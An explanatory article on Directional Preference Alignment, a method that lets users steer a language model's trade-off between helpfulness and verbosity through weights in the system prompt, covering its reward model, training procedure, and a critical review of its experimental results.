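# Directional Preference Alignment: steering a language model with a user's preference direction

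## Why one reward score cannot serve users who disagree

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) trains a single large language model to follow different trade-offs between goals, such as helpfulness and brevity, which each user sets with numbers in the prompt. Haoxiang Wang, Yong Lin and six colleagues from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology introduced it in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, which they released in February 2024 and presented that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They proposed DPA to address a weakness in the usual way of training chatbots, which reduces everyone's preferences to one score.

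### From many opinions to one score

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers first train it to reproduce example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that matches people's choices as closely as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that score higher.

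The reward model usually rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If $r(B)$ and $r(C)$ are the scores of two answers, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers B to C at

$$P(B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of about 0.69 means odds of two to one. In the last stage of training, the developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weight of that penalty, $\tau$ in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), is typically small.

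Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) achieves much the same result without a separate reward model, by training the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. But its derivation starts from the same formula, so it also treats the pairs as evidence of one ranking that everybody shares.

### Two users against one

Wang and colleagues give the example of three users who read answers to the prompt "Explain the moon landing". Users 1 and 3 prefer answer B to answer C, and User 2 prefers C to B. The paper suggests length as the reason, but its description is inconsistent because it makes C the longer answer and says that User 2, who likes concise answers, prefers it. The example makes sense only if C is the shorter answer or if the users' preferences are swapped, as the paper's ordering symbols suggest. Either way, two users disagree with the third, and a reward model with a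 single score ranks the answers as the majority does.

How badly User 2 fares depends on the last stage of training. Suppose the people who label the comparisons split as these users do. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.69 in favour of B, which accurately reflects the split. But if the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the best policy under the RLHF objective favours B by odds of $2^{1/\tau}$ to one. The odds are two to one when $\tau$ is 1, but when $\tau$ is 0.1 they rise to 1,024 to one, and the third of users who want C almost never get it.

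Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that developers commonly merge several annotators' labels by majority vote before training the reward model. This removes the minority's preference from the training data, so the two-to-one split becomes a win for B.

Wang and colleagues incorrectly call their example a Condorcet paradox, a term from voting theory. The paradox requires at least three options and majority preferences that form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give the standard case. One third of a population ranks three answers 1, 2, 3; another third ranks them 2, 3, 1; the last third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce this, since answer 1 would have to score above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. The users of the moon-landing prompt disagree only about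 B and C, and two options cannot form a cycle. Wang and colleagues' own diagram shows the reward model ranking all its answers in a single order.

Disagreement about length alone would not normally produce a cycle either. If each reader has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it, majority votes between pairs of answers produce a consistent ranking, which is a classic result of voting theory.

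Cycles are still a problem for reward models. Liu and colleagues prove that, exact ties aside, a reward model can match the majority on every pair of answers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also show that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, if at least three labellers rank the answers at random. Random ranking is a strong assumption, but they extend the result to rankings that favour some answers within fixed bounds. With only three answers, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the possible rankings produce a cycle.

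The case against averaging does not depend on any of this. In the theorem, a reward model succeeds when it ranks answers as the majority does, which is exactly when User 2 loses out.

Pooling annotators' labels cancels mistakes but not differences in taste. The majority is the best guide to what everybody wants when people basically agree and their labels differ only because some were tired or misread the question. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of answers, and found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Verbosity, meaning how much detail the annotators wanted, played a part in 38% and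 44%, more than any other cause. Most of the disagreement was therefore a matter of taste.

Standard reward models did a poor job of registering disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the merged HelpSteer2 labels, which use a five-point scale. Its scores for two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when the annotators agreed which was better, and still differed by 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in both directions.

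### Why length was a natural test

Verbosity bias is the tendency of human and AI judges to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. It was a familiar complaint by early 2024. Wang and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues (2023), who classed 77% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions as verbose, and Yuan and colleagues (2024), who found that the average answer grew to 2.5 times its original length over repeated rounds of DPO. The developers of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which use a language model (typically GPT-4) to judge other models' answers, had noticed the bias in their judges, and AlpacaEval's second version adjusted for length.

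Later measurements support the part of the claim about people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, a stronger association than for any other feature they measured. The ratings date from late 2023, so they reflect reactions to the models of that time. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how people choose between chatbots that search the web, also found that people clearly preferred longer answers, but the preference was less than half as strong when they only wanted to look up a fact.

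People vary around this average. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the typical person's weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, roughly one person in eleven rates longer answers lower. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, but the relative importance participants assigned to broad qualities such as factuality or creativity had no detectable relationship with that weight. Estimating personal weights from past ratings, with a median of six conversations per person, did not detectably improve predictions of which answer that person would prefer. These results support letting users state a preference about length directly.

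Recent evidence conflicts on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no relation between the difference in length and the verdict, with all correlations below 0.011. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version (−0.12).

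All five of those models were also among the 21, so the difference must come from the method. Llama 3.3 scores 0.001 by one measure and +0.44 by the other. Padded pairs are the better test of bias itself because they hold the content fixed, whereas a correlation across a benchmark's existing answers mixes length with quality. However, Soumik had only 50 padded pairs, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single set of judging instructions.

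Reward models' treatment of length has also changed, and some now penalise long answers too much. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one written in either about 171 or about 477 words. Length should not affect how often the correct answer wins, but it did in all five models. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Such a correction changes the fixed setting for every user, so anyone who wanted the old setting is now in User 2's position.

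Length also suited a first test of DPA for practical reasons. People disagree about how long answers should be, and anyone can check length by counting words. HelpSteer, a public dataset used to train DPA's reward model, already included human ratings of verbosity. Helpfulness and verbosity scores also rise together, so training for helpfulness tends to raise verbosity, which is a problem for users who want short, helpful answers.

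### Several scores instead of one

The first difference between DPA and ordinary RLHF is that DPA gives each answer a separate score for each objective, such as helpfulness or verbosity. The list of these scores is a reward vector.

Suppose four trains run between two cities: one costs €20 and takes six hours, one costs €45 and takes four, one costs €50 and takes five, and one costs €90 and takes two. Each ticket's price and travel time are like the scores in an answer's reward vector. Nobody who cares only about price and time should buy the €50 ticket, because the €45 train is both cheaper and faster. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls such an alternative a Pareto improvement, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of the four trains is a Pareto improvement on any of the other three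 tickets, so those three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which one objective can improve only if another gets worse.

The best ticket on the front depends on the traveller. For a student who values an hour at €10, it is the €20 ticket, and for a consultant who values an hour at €30, it is the €90 ticket. A travel agent who averaged their two values, to get €20 an hour, would sell both of them the €45 ticket, which neither would have chosen.

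A single reward score fixes how much each goal counts relative to the others before any user states a preference. Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) lets each user set that trade-off by specifying a direction in the space of scores.

### Three kinds of pluralism

In the same month as the DPA paper, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to do justice to people who disagree.

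A model with *Overton pluralism* gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. This approach suits requests for advice on contested matters, where seeing the alternatives helps a person think. It would serve User 2 poorly on the moon-landing prompt, because it would give both explanations to someone who wanted less to read.

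*Distributional pluralism* requires a model to give each answer as often as some chosen population would. Researchers who use models to simulate surveys need this, and ordinary alignment training seems to make models worse at it. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of US respondents, using a measure where zero means identical distributions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 0.37 before alignment and 0.53 after. But even a model that matched the three users perfectly would write the short answer a third of the time, regardless of which user asked.

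Under *steerable pluralism*, a model takes on a given value, perspective or trade-off when someone directs it to, and its answer faithfully reflects that choice. User 2 can ask for brevity and get it without making the answers worse for other users. DPA fits this definition, and also Sorensen and colleagues' narrower idea of a model that can be steered between weighted trade-offs while in use. They set an exact condition for such a model: when steered to a particular weighting, it must do at least as well by that weighting as it does when steered to any other. In early 2024 they knew of no standard benchmark for this.

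They also see difficulties with steering, because someone has to decide which attributes users may steer towards, and broad labels for groups of people invite stereotypes. Trade-offs raise a further objection. Many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values hold that some values have no common measure, so no exchange rate between them makes sense. DPA assumes that such a rate exists. This assumption is easy to grant for helpfulness against length, but it would be much harder to grant for, say, honesty against kindness.

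## How DPA scores answers and represents a preference

Before training a language model, DPA needs a reward model with several outputs and a way to write a user's preference as numbers.

### The reward model

Wang and colleagues built their reward model from Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model with about seven billion parameters. A language model turns its last internal representation of a text into a prediction of the next word. They added a second output layer, a linear regression head, which turns the same representation into ten numbers. During training the model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and the loss is the squared distance between its scores $\tilde r$ and the labels $r$:

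$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde r(x,y) - r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

They kept the ordinary next-word loss alongside this one because it made the scores more accurate at no cost that they noticed.

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from which of two answers was preferred. Regression needs a rating for every answer, and two public datasets supply these ratings. *HelpSteer* describes the smaller one, which Zhilin Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected at Nvidia. About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, judging each answer by itself. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.26 with helpfulness, compared with 0.85 for correctness, which suggests that the annotators were not simply rewarding length.

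The larger dataset, UltraFeedback, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score. The reward model's first five outputs predict the HelpSteer ratings and the other five predict the UltraFeedback ratings, all rescaled from 0 to 100.

DPA uses only half of these outputs. Its helpfulness score is the average of four UltraFeedback ratings, leaving out the overall score, and so reflects GPT-4's judgement. Its verbosity score is the HelpSteer rating, which reflects human judgement. UltraFeedback has no verbosity labels, so the reward model must generalize from HelpSteer's different prompts and answers when it scores the verbosity of an UltraFeedback answer.

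Haoxiang Wang's model card for the reward model includes a scored example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the answer is a bare list of nine words. The four UltraFeedback outputs average 57.6 and the verbosity output is 35.9, so DPA would represent this answer as (57.6, 35.9). According to the card, HelpSteer ratings from 0 to 4 correspond to scores from 10 to 90, with 20 points per step. On the original scale, the predicted verbosity is 1.3, and the human rating was 2.

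DPA inherits such errors from its reward model. Wang and colleagues name this dependence as DPA's main limitation, because fine-tuning may amplify any bias in the reward model, and the language model may learn to produce harmful content that the reward model fails to recognise.

### A preference as a direction

A user's preference is a vector $v$ with one weight for each objective. The score of an answer for that user is the weighted sum

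$$R(x,v,y) = v \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_i v_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad \lVert v\rVert = 1$$

This is linear scoring, also known as linear scalarization. The condition on the right makes $v$ a unit vector, meaning the squares of its weights add up to one. With two objectives, a single angle then describes the preference. At 0° the vector is (1, 0), which counts helpfulness and ignores verbosity. At −45° it is (0.707, −0.707), which gives equal weight to helpfulness and brevity. DPA's training draws directions from the range between these two angles, called the trained range.

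Suppose a model can write four answers to a prompt, with the invented scores below.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0.8, −0.6) | Score at (0.707, −0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 60 | **78.0** | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| B | 74 | 48 | 74.0 | **30.4** | 18.4 |
| C | 66 | 38 | 66.0 | 30.0 | **19.8** |
| D | 69 | 45 | 69.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets A. Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 4 points and verbosity by 12, so B overtakes A once reducing verbosity counts more than a third as much as helpfulness, at about −18.4°. Moving from B to C lowers helpfulness by 8 points and verbosity by 10, so C overtakes B beyond about −38.7°. Between those angles the user gets B, so small changes of direction within that range don't change the answer.

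### Length, sign and scale

Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every score by ten but doesn't change the ranking. A user who chose (8, −6) would get the same answer as one who chose (0.8, −0.6), so DPA loses nothing by requiring unit vectors.

That holds because DPA selects the answer with the highest score. Under the usual RLHF objective, which penalises drift from the starting model, the length of the vector would matter. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, another method for serving many preferences with one model, give the best policy under that objective. With $\tau$ again as the weight of the penalty, it is

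$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Doubling $v$ has the same effect as halving $\tau$. At (0.8, −0.6), B scores 0.4 points higher than C. If the starting model is equally likely to write either and $\tau$ is 1, the best policy favours B by odds of about 1.5 to one. At (1.6, −1.2), the lead doubles to 0.8 points and the odds rise to about 2.2 to one. The length of the vector would then express how strongly the user holds the preference, which a unit vector cannot do because its length is fixed at 1.

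A negative weight lets DPA penalize verbosity. Zhong and colleagues use only weights that are never negative and add up to one. Applied to helpfulness and verbosity, any such weights that give helpfulness some weight pick A, which scores highest on both. They can ignore verbosity but can't favor shorter answers. A developer could instead score brevity, as 100 minus verbosity. Weights of 4/7 on helpfulness and 3/7 on brevity would then rank the answers exactly as (0.8, −0.6) does, but users couldn't ask for more detail. Signed weights can express both preferences, although DPA's training includes no positive weights on verbosity.

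The effect of an angle also depends on how the developer scales the scores. At −45° the user will give up one point of helpfulness to save one point of verbosity, and the developer decides how much helpfulness or verbosity a point represents. If all the verbosity scores in the table were half as large, the switches would come at about −33.7° and −58.0°. The user at −45° would then get B instead of C, and no direction in the trained range would pick C. Adding a constant to all the verbosity scores would not change which answer each direction picks.

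### Whether helpfulness and brevity conflict

Users need a control for length only if helpfulness and concision often favour different answers. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, checked this with HelpSteer's human ratings. They compared answers to the same prompt and reversed the verbosity rating to get a rating for concision. Helpfulness and concision favoured different answers in 77.4% of 15,663 pairs. The figure was 2.7% for helpfulness and correctness, and 6.7% for helpfulness and coherence. They dropped ties, so the 77.4% covers only pairs whose answers differed on both ratings. The share among all pairs must be lower.

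They also trained versions of Llama 2 with different weights on helpfulness and concision. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the helpfulness score from 0.573 to 0.696, but it also lengthened the average answer from 41 words to 217. At a weight of 0.4, however, this stage of training shortened the average answer from 202 words to 84 without reducing helpfulness (0.621 before, 0.628 after).

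The models Tsoi and Dönmez trained on UltraFeedback are harder to interpret. GPT-4's ratings for honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness mostly agreed with its ratings for helpfulness, so training should have improved each along with helpfulness. Instead, the score for the second objective fell at every weight. The answers had become very long, up to about 970 words on average, and most of them repeated some sequence of four words. Suppressing repetition shortened the answers by 59% on average and raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, but it hardly changed the scores of the HelpSteer models.

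Length and repetition had therefore distorted the comparison, but it is unclear why. The reward model may penalise repetition itself, or the new answers may really have been better. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that only an independent evaluator could settle this, because the same reward model scored both versions. They suggest that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback follow length more closely than the human ratings in HelpSteer do.

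That possibility matters for DPA because its helpfulness score comes from UltraFeedback, and calling the score "helpfulness" does not remove length from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each point of verbosity adds 0.2 points to the helpfulness score, whatever the answer contains. The real weight on verbosity is then $v_2 + 0.2\,v_1$. A user who asks for −15° effectively gets about −4°, and a user who chooses 0° to ignore length ends up rewarding padding. Tsoi and Dönmez did not test DPA's own reward model.

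### The answer that no direction picks

Answer D never wins in the example, although no other answer beats it on both scores. B is more helpful but wordier, and C is shorter but less helpful, so D is on the Pareto front for someone who wants helpful, short answers. D loses because it lies below the straight line between B and C. At D's verbosity of 45, that line passes through a helpfulness of 71.6, and D has only 69. Either B or C therefore scores higher than D for any positive weight on helpfulness.

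D can still be a reasonable choice. A reader who accepts no verbosity score above 45 should choose D over C, because D is the more helpful of the two answers that qualify. A non-linear rule can also pick D, such as one that minimises the larger of the two shortfalls from the best available scores.

Wang and colleagues justify linear scoring by saying that trying all the weights covers a significant part of the Pareto front. One paper they cite for the approach has a main result that weighs against this. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), which also has Han Zhao as an author, studied simple linear networks that learn several prediction tasks at once. It proved that, in the two extreme cases of network size it analysed, weighted sums generally cannot reach the whole front when the network is too small to fit all the tasks. Hu, Xian and colleagues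 also tried 100,000 random weightings on three robotics tasks. The solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two tasks and missed a large region of balanced solutions.

Their theorem does not directly count against DPA's experiment, because the failure they describe needs at least three tasks. Their condition for full coverage requires that, after reversing the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions, no two tasks correlate negatively. With two tasks, reversing one is always enough to meet it. D shows a simpler failure that needs only two objectives and a limited set of answers.

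Hu and colleagues themselves give a good reply, which is that a model can choose between answers at random. A model that writes B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time averages 71.6 for helpfulness and 45 for verbosity. That beats D on helpfulness and matches it on verbosity. Random mixtures can reach every point on the line between any two answers, so the set of attainable averages is convex, with no dents in its edge. Every point on the front is therefore optimal for some set of weights, by a standard theorem of geometry.

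Zhong and colleagues use the same argument to prove that their method can recover essentially the whole front with linear scoring. They assume that the model can represent any probability distribution over answers and can reach the optimum for every preference. The first assumption suits language models, which already sample their words at random, but the second is hard to satisfy in any real training run.

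The reply also works only for averages. The reader with the limit of 45 would get B, at 48, seven times out of ten. No direction makes the 70/30 mixture the single best choice, because B, C and all their mixtures tie at the switching angle, and on either side of it one answer alone scores highest. This matters less across many prompts, because each prompt has its own switching angles. The average length of a user's answers can therefore change gradually, even though the best answer to any one prompt changes in jumps.

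### Asking for scores instead of a trade-off

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put numbers for several objectives in the prompt a few months before DPA did, but its numbers mean something different from DPA's. SteerLM trains a model to predict an answer's ratings, uses that model to label a large set of answers, and then fine-tunes a language model to reproduce each answer given the prompt and the answer's ratings. A user then asks for the ratings they want.

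However, a user can ask for a combination of ratings that no answer has. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Very few words may not be enough for a helpful summary, and SteerLM's training includes no examples of how to handle an impossible request. In the table above, a request for (78, 38) would combine A's helpfulness with C's brevity, and the result would be unpredictable.

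Answers may not match the requested ratings even when those ratings are achievable. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does not explicitly make them match. The paper's revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers and adds a training stage that moves the model towards those with the right ratings. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the original format for comparison, in a model fine-tuned with a list of attributes and levels in front of each question.

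Every preference direction has a best answer for every prompt, because at least one of the available answers has the highest weighted sum. The model may still fail to write that answer.

A user who sets a direction gives up control over the level of verbosity. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives a verbosity of 48 on the example prompt but might give 20 or 70 on another, depending on how much helpfulness the extra detail adds. That suits a user who wants answers as long as they need to be. A user who must fill a fixed space would be better off with a target, if it is attainable. With a target, a user could even select D, which no sensible direction would select.

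### The preference in the prompt

In the released model, the user's direction goes into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Haoxiang Wang's card for the language model gives the template. It begins by describing a helpful, respectful, honest and harmless assistant, and then states the objective as a formula. For a direction of −15°, the second sentence is:

> Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*97 + verbosity\*-26

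The weights are the cosine and sine of the angle, multiplied by 100 and rounded to whole numbers. Rounding makes the vector slightly longer than a unit vector, but the angle is still 15.0° to one decimal place. The card's lowest suggested weight for helpfulness is 71, which corresponds to −45°, the end of the trained range.

With these weights, A scores 6,006 and B scores 5,930 among the four invented answers. A mild request for brevity would therefore produce the same answer as no request.

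When the language model is in use, it receives the formula as ordinary text, and no reward model computes the scores. The card therefore describes the maximisation as implicit, since fine-tuning has to teach the language model which kinds of answer go with which numbers.

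## How DPA trains the model and what the tests found

To teach a language model what the numbers in its system prompt mean, Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate answers they had selected with the reward model. The selection depended on the direction, so the same question could be paired with a long answer for one direction and a short answer for another.

### The objective

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v)$ be the probability that a language model with parameters $\theta$ writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when the system prompt contains direction $v$. DPA's training objective is

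$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P_v}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,v)}\big[\,v\cdot r(x,y)\,\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is how well the model's answers score for a user with direction $v$. The outer average is over users drawn from $P_v$, which represents the population the developer wants to serve. Wang and colleagues drew the angle uniformly from the trained range of −45° to 0° instead of estimating $P_v$ from real users. They saw no need for positive weights on verbosity because training for helpfulness already lengthens answers.

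This choice determines how much each kind of user counts. Among the four invented answers in the previous section, A would score highest for 41% of the sampled directions, B for 45% and C for 14%. A model could give poor answers to users who prefer C and still lose little on average. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) finds that a distribution fixed in advance can leave the harder trade-offs under-trained.

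### Choosing the best of 16

The usual way to maximise such an objective is PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model after scoring each batch of its answers. Wang and colleagues avoided it because it is unstable, needs many samples and takes a lot of GPU memory. They instead used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Meta had used for Llama 2.

From the second round onwards, the researchers drew five directions for every prompt. The current model wrote 16 answers under each direction, and the reward model scored them. For each direction, the researchers kept only the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores. They then put that direction into the system prompt and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the answer, as in ordinary SFT.

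Suppose the model writes the same four answers to a question, A, B, C and D, under both (1, 0) and (0.707, −0.707). The training process keeps A for the first direction and C for the second. The model is then fine-tuned on the same question with two different answers. Only the numbers in the system prompt distinguish the two cases, so the model has to use them to predict both answers well.

Selection also improves the answers overall. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 16 answers scores on average about 7 points above the mean. If the model learns to write such answers routinely, the next round has a better set to choose from. The objective does not penalize drifting from the starting model, but at least every selected answer is one that the previous model could write.

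The first round needed a different source of answers because the SFT model had not been trained on directions and could not follow them. Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model, which takes target scores instead of a direction, and used it to generate 80 answers per prompt for various combinations of helpfulness and verbosity. Later rounds also used 80 answers per prompt, with 16 for each of five directions.

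### Four rounds on two halves of the data

A model may repeat memorised answers to prompts it has trained on, so its 16 answers to a prompt could be nearly identical, leaving little to choose from. Wang and colleagues therefore split UltraFeedback's prompts into two halves. They trained the SteerLM model on the second half and had it answer prompts from the first. They then fine-tuned a model on those answers and had it answer prompts from the second half, and they kept alternating the halves for four rounds.

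Every round started from the original SFT checkpoint. If training had continued from the previous round's model, that model would have been trained on both halves of the prompts by the end of round two, leaving no unseen prompts. Gains from one round therefore carried over to the next only through the answers the earlier model generated.

About 15% of each round's training data consisted of original UltraFeedback answers. Wang and colleagues added them to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of existing abilities that often accompanies this kind of training. They reported that each round took about 60 GPU hours on a machine with eight A6000 graphics cards, or 240 for all four rounds.

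### The test on reward scores

The first test used 2,000 validation prompts from UltraFeedback and ten evenly spaced directions. The DPA model generated two answers for each pair of prompt and direction, and the reward model scored them for helpfulness and verbosity. Wang and colleagues then averaged the scores for each direction, which gave ten points that form a curve.

The researchers compared this curve with three other models: the SFT model from which DPA started, Zephyr-β, and a SteerLM model. Zephyr-β's developers had trained it with DPO from the same SFT model, and it was the best model of its size when it came out. From the first round onwards, DPA's curve lay above all three, so DPA was more helpful at the same verbosity. The curve also moved outward with every round.

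According to the paper, the ten directions run from (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707). If that were right, the test would have rewarded verbosity and almost entirely missed the trained range, so the paper appears to have left out a minus sign. The paper's diagram of the method has the same problem. It gives the weights as 0.8 and 0.6, but an answer with scores of 57 and 51 gets a weighted score of 15, which is correct only if the second weight is −0.6.

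The result shows that the training did what it was designed to do, but it is weak evidence that the answers were better. The reward model used in the test had also selected the training answers, and choosing the highest of 16 scores favours answers that the model overrates. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 4 points and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 3. The highest-scoring answer will then score about 8.8 points above average, but its quality will be only about 5.7 points above average. Any bias that the language model has learned from the reward model would also score as an improvement in this test.

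DPA also had advantages unrelated to directions. Zephyr-β learned from answers that UltraFeedback already contained, while DPA had four rounds of fresh samples and a reward model that had also learned from HelpSteer's human labels. These differences remain even though, as Wang and colleagues stress, all the models used UltraFeedback and came from the same SFT model. They ran no ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. For example, running the same four rounds with the direction fixed at (1, 0) would have shown how much of the gain came from repeated sampling alone.

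The comparison probably also put SteerLM at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues picked five verbosity scores and paired each with the highest helpfulness score found for it in UltraFeedback. Many prompts may have no answer with such a combination, and Wang and colleagues expected SteerLM to handle impossible requests badly. The SFT and DPO models received their usual prompts, so the test doesn't show whether simply asking them for a short answer would have worked as well as DPA.

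The published examples differ greatly in length. At (0.8, −0.6), the DPA model summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in 140 characters, compared with 869 for the DPO model. In Wang's card for the released model, a summary of the same play at −15° is more than 200 words long. These are single examples that the developers chose, and the two requests were worded slightly differently.

### The test with an outside judge

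AlpacaEval 2.0 is a more independent test. It has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Wang and colleagues tested the fourth-round model with several directions and plotted its win rates against the average length of its answers. DPA did better than SteerLM, but they describe it only as "competitive" with DPO. All the models' win rates on the chart are very roughly between 5% and 12%.

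DPA's clear lead over DPO in the first test shrank to rough parity in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo score responses differently, so a close fit to one does not guarantee a good result with the other. That is plausible, but the reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings to score helpfulness. Neither test included human raters, and if the lead did not carry over to a judge from the same family, there is little reason to assume that it would carry over to people.

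The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also wasn't given the direction the user had requested, so a short answer at −45° could lose to a longer one even if it was what the user wanted. AlpacaEval can therefore measure how much brevity lowers the win rate under this judge, but not how well the model serves a user who asked for short answers.

### Adding harmlessness

The main experiments used two objectives and one model with seven billion parameters. In an appendix to the conference version, Wang and colleagues added harmlessness as a third objective and used a smaller model, Gemma-2B. The harmlessness score came from BeaverTails, a dataset in which three annotators judged whether each answer was safe. Training took three rounds, and the directions always gave helpfulness more weight than harmlessness.

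They compared the DPA model with a DPO version of Gemma-2B on prompts from RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets. They used a reward model that had played no part in DPA's training to pick the better answer. The table gives DPA's win rates in per cent, with the weight on verbosity set to zero throughout.

| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
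| 1.00 | 0.00 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 66.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 66.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.26 | 45.9 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| 0.92 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 65.9 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 65.6 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 44.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 49.9 | 63.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that DPA matches or beats DPO for some directions. Only the last row supports this across all four categories, and they chose it after seeing results for seven directions. With the direction set to pure helpfulness, DPA lost to DPO more often than it won in every category except safety.

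The safety column raises more doubt about steering. DPA beat DPO at every setting, but a higher weight on harmlessness did not raise the win rate, and the equal weighting in the last row had the lowest safety figure. This may be because the judge gave one overall score instead of rating harmlessness separately, so a more cautious answer could lose for being less useful. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that a user could make this model safer by changing the preference weights.

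### The released model outside its trained range

In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user of the released 7B model could get a better answer by requesting a slightly different preference direction. Their method takes five directions within 30° of the requested one and has the model write one answer under each. It then scores all five answers by the requested direction and returns the best. For comparison, they had the model write five answers under the requested direction and chose the best in the same way.

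GPT-4o-mini received the requested weights and compared the two winning answers. On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the answer from the neighbouring directions won 55.1% of comparisons at 10° and 69.1% at 45°.

These angles are positive, and the eight directions Mao and colleagues list run from (0.985, 0.174) to (0.707, 0.707), so all of them specify more verbosity and lie outside DPA's trained range. The results concern a user who wants more detail and types a positive number, as the prompt format allows. They don't directly apply to requests for brevity, which DPA was designed to handle.

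If the model followed such numbers well, the answers that score best under a direction's weighting should come from requesting that direction. This is essentially the condition for steerability that Sorensen and colleagues proposed. Mao and colleagues argue that the model performs worse on unfamiliar directions and that neighbouring ones are more familiar. But five answers under five different directions are also likely to vary more than five under one, and the best answer in a more varied set can score higher even if the set's average is no better. A direct test would compare average scores under each direction, or count the words in the answers as the angle changes.

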